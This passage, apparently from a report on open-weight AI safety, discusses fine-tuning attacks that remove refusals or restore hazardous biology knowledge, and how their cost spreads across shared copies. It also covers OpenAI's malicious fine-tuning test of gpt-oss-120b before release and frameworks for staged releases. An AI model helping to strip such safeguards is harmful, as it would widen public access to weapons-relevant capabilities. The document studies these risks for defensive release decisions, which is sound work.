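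That is about 3,700 downloads per model. A $50 attack spread over that many copies costs just over a cent per copy, and a $50,000 attack would cost less than $14 per copy. The figures come from the tool's creator, and a download isn't necessarily a user, let alone a malicious one. But they show that the cost to the first attacker is a poor guide to the cost to everyone else.

The reply is weaker for safeguards that remove hazardous knowledge than for those that preserve refusals. Many people dislike refusals for harmless reasons and are willing to share a model without them. Someone who has paid to restore knowledge of biological weapons has fewer harmless reasons to publish the result and more reason to avoid attention. Partial protection is therefore most useful when few people can defeat it and those people are unlikely to share the result. No study has measured how often this happens.

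The hardware needed to run a very large model also limits sharing, but renting that hardware is easier than training a model, so the requirement may not hold back a small organised group for long.

### Attacking the model to decide on its release

A developer can also use a fine-tuning attack purely as a test, to learn what a malicious user could make the model do. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two gpt-oss models, this way before releasing them in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues explain that makers of other open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. That refusal rate is little help in predicting how an altered version would behave.

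They made one version that almost never refused and others that they trained to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They then asked whether these versions were dangerous in absolute terms and how much they added to what was already available. To answer the first question, they mainly compared the versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. To answer the second, they compared the versions with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

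In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. In tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. In cybersecurity, it scored below o3 on every test, and the extra training barely helped. The original model hadn't refused the tasks, and most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools.

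Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities available to the public but would not greatly advance them. They say this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The researchers lacked the capacity to fine-tune the other open-weight models as well, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much gpt-oss adds. The absolute result is less certain, because OpenAI's training dataset was fairly small and a real attacker might find better data or tools. Wallace and colleagues also warn against looking only at what each release adds, because a series of small steps could reach a dangerous level without any one of them looking important. The standard of comparison also changes over time, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk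 Management* (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only six months to a year.

Published guidance has since adopted this kind of test. Tse and colleagues call it a necessary step before an open release. In their framework, a developer should publish the weights in full only if the risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned versions. If the risk is tolerable only with further safeguards, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. If the risk crosses a red line, the developer should suspend the release. The Singapore Consensus also calls for tests with malicious fine-tuning, but states that nobody yet knows how to estimate the worst case rigorously.

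Public accounts of such tests on 2026 models are less detailed than OpenAI's. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages because of the model's potential for misuse. It first let selected security partners test the model, then gave wider access through its own servers, and released the weights last. Tse and colleagues' description of this release mentions safety evaluations but not fine-tuning attacks. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), which Thinking Machines Lab published after releasing its Inkling models, also favours staged releases and calls for research on separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence.

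The test also helps a developer decide whether to train against fine-tuning attacks. If the model is acceptable with every safeguard removed, its release doesn't depend on tamper resistance, and a method like TAR would damage the model for little benefit. If the unprotected model would be unacceptable, the defence would have to hold against every capable attacker, and independent tests give no reason to expect that. The training makes most sense between these two cases, when the main worry is accidental damage or attackers with small budgets and the model loses little ability.

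Developers must decide whether to filter the training data before pretraining, because one who discovers a problem just before release would have to pretrain the model again. Tse and colleagues therefore ask developers to estimate before training how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards. They report that this difference increases with model size.
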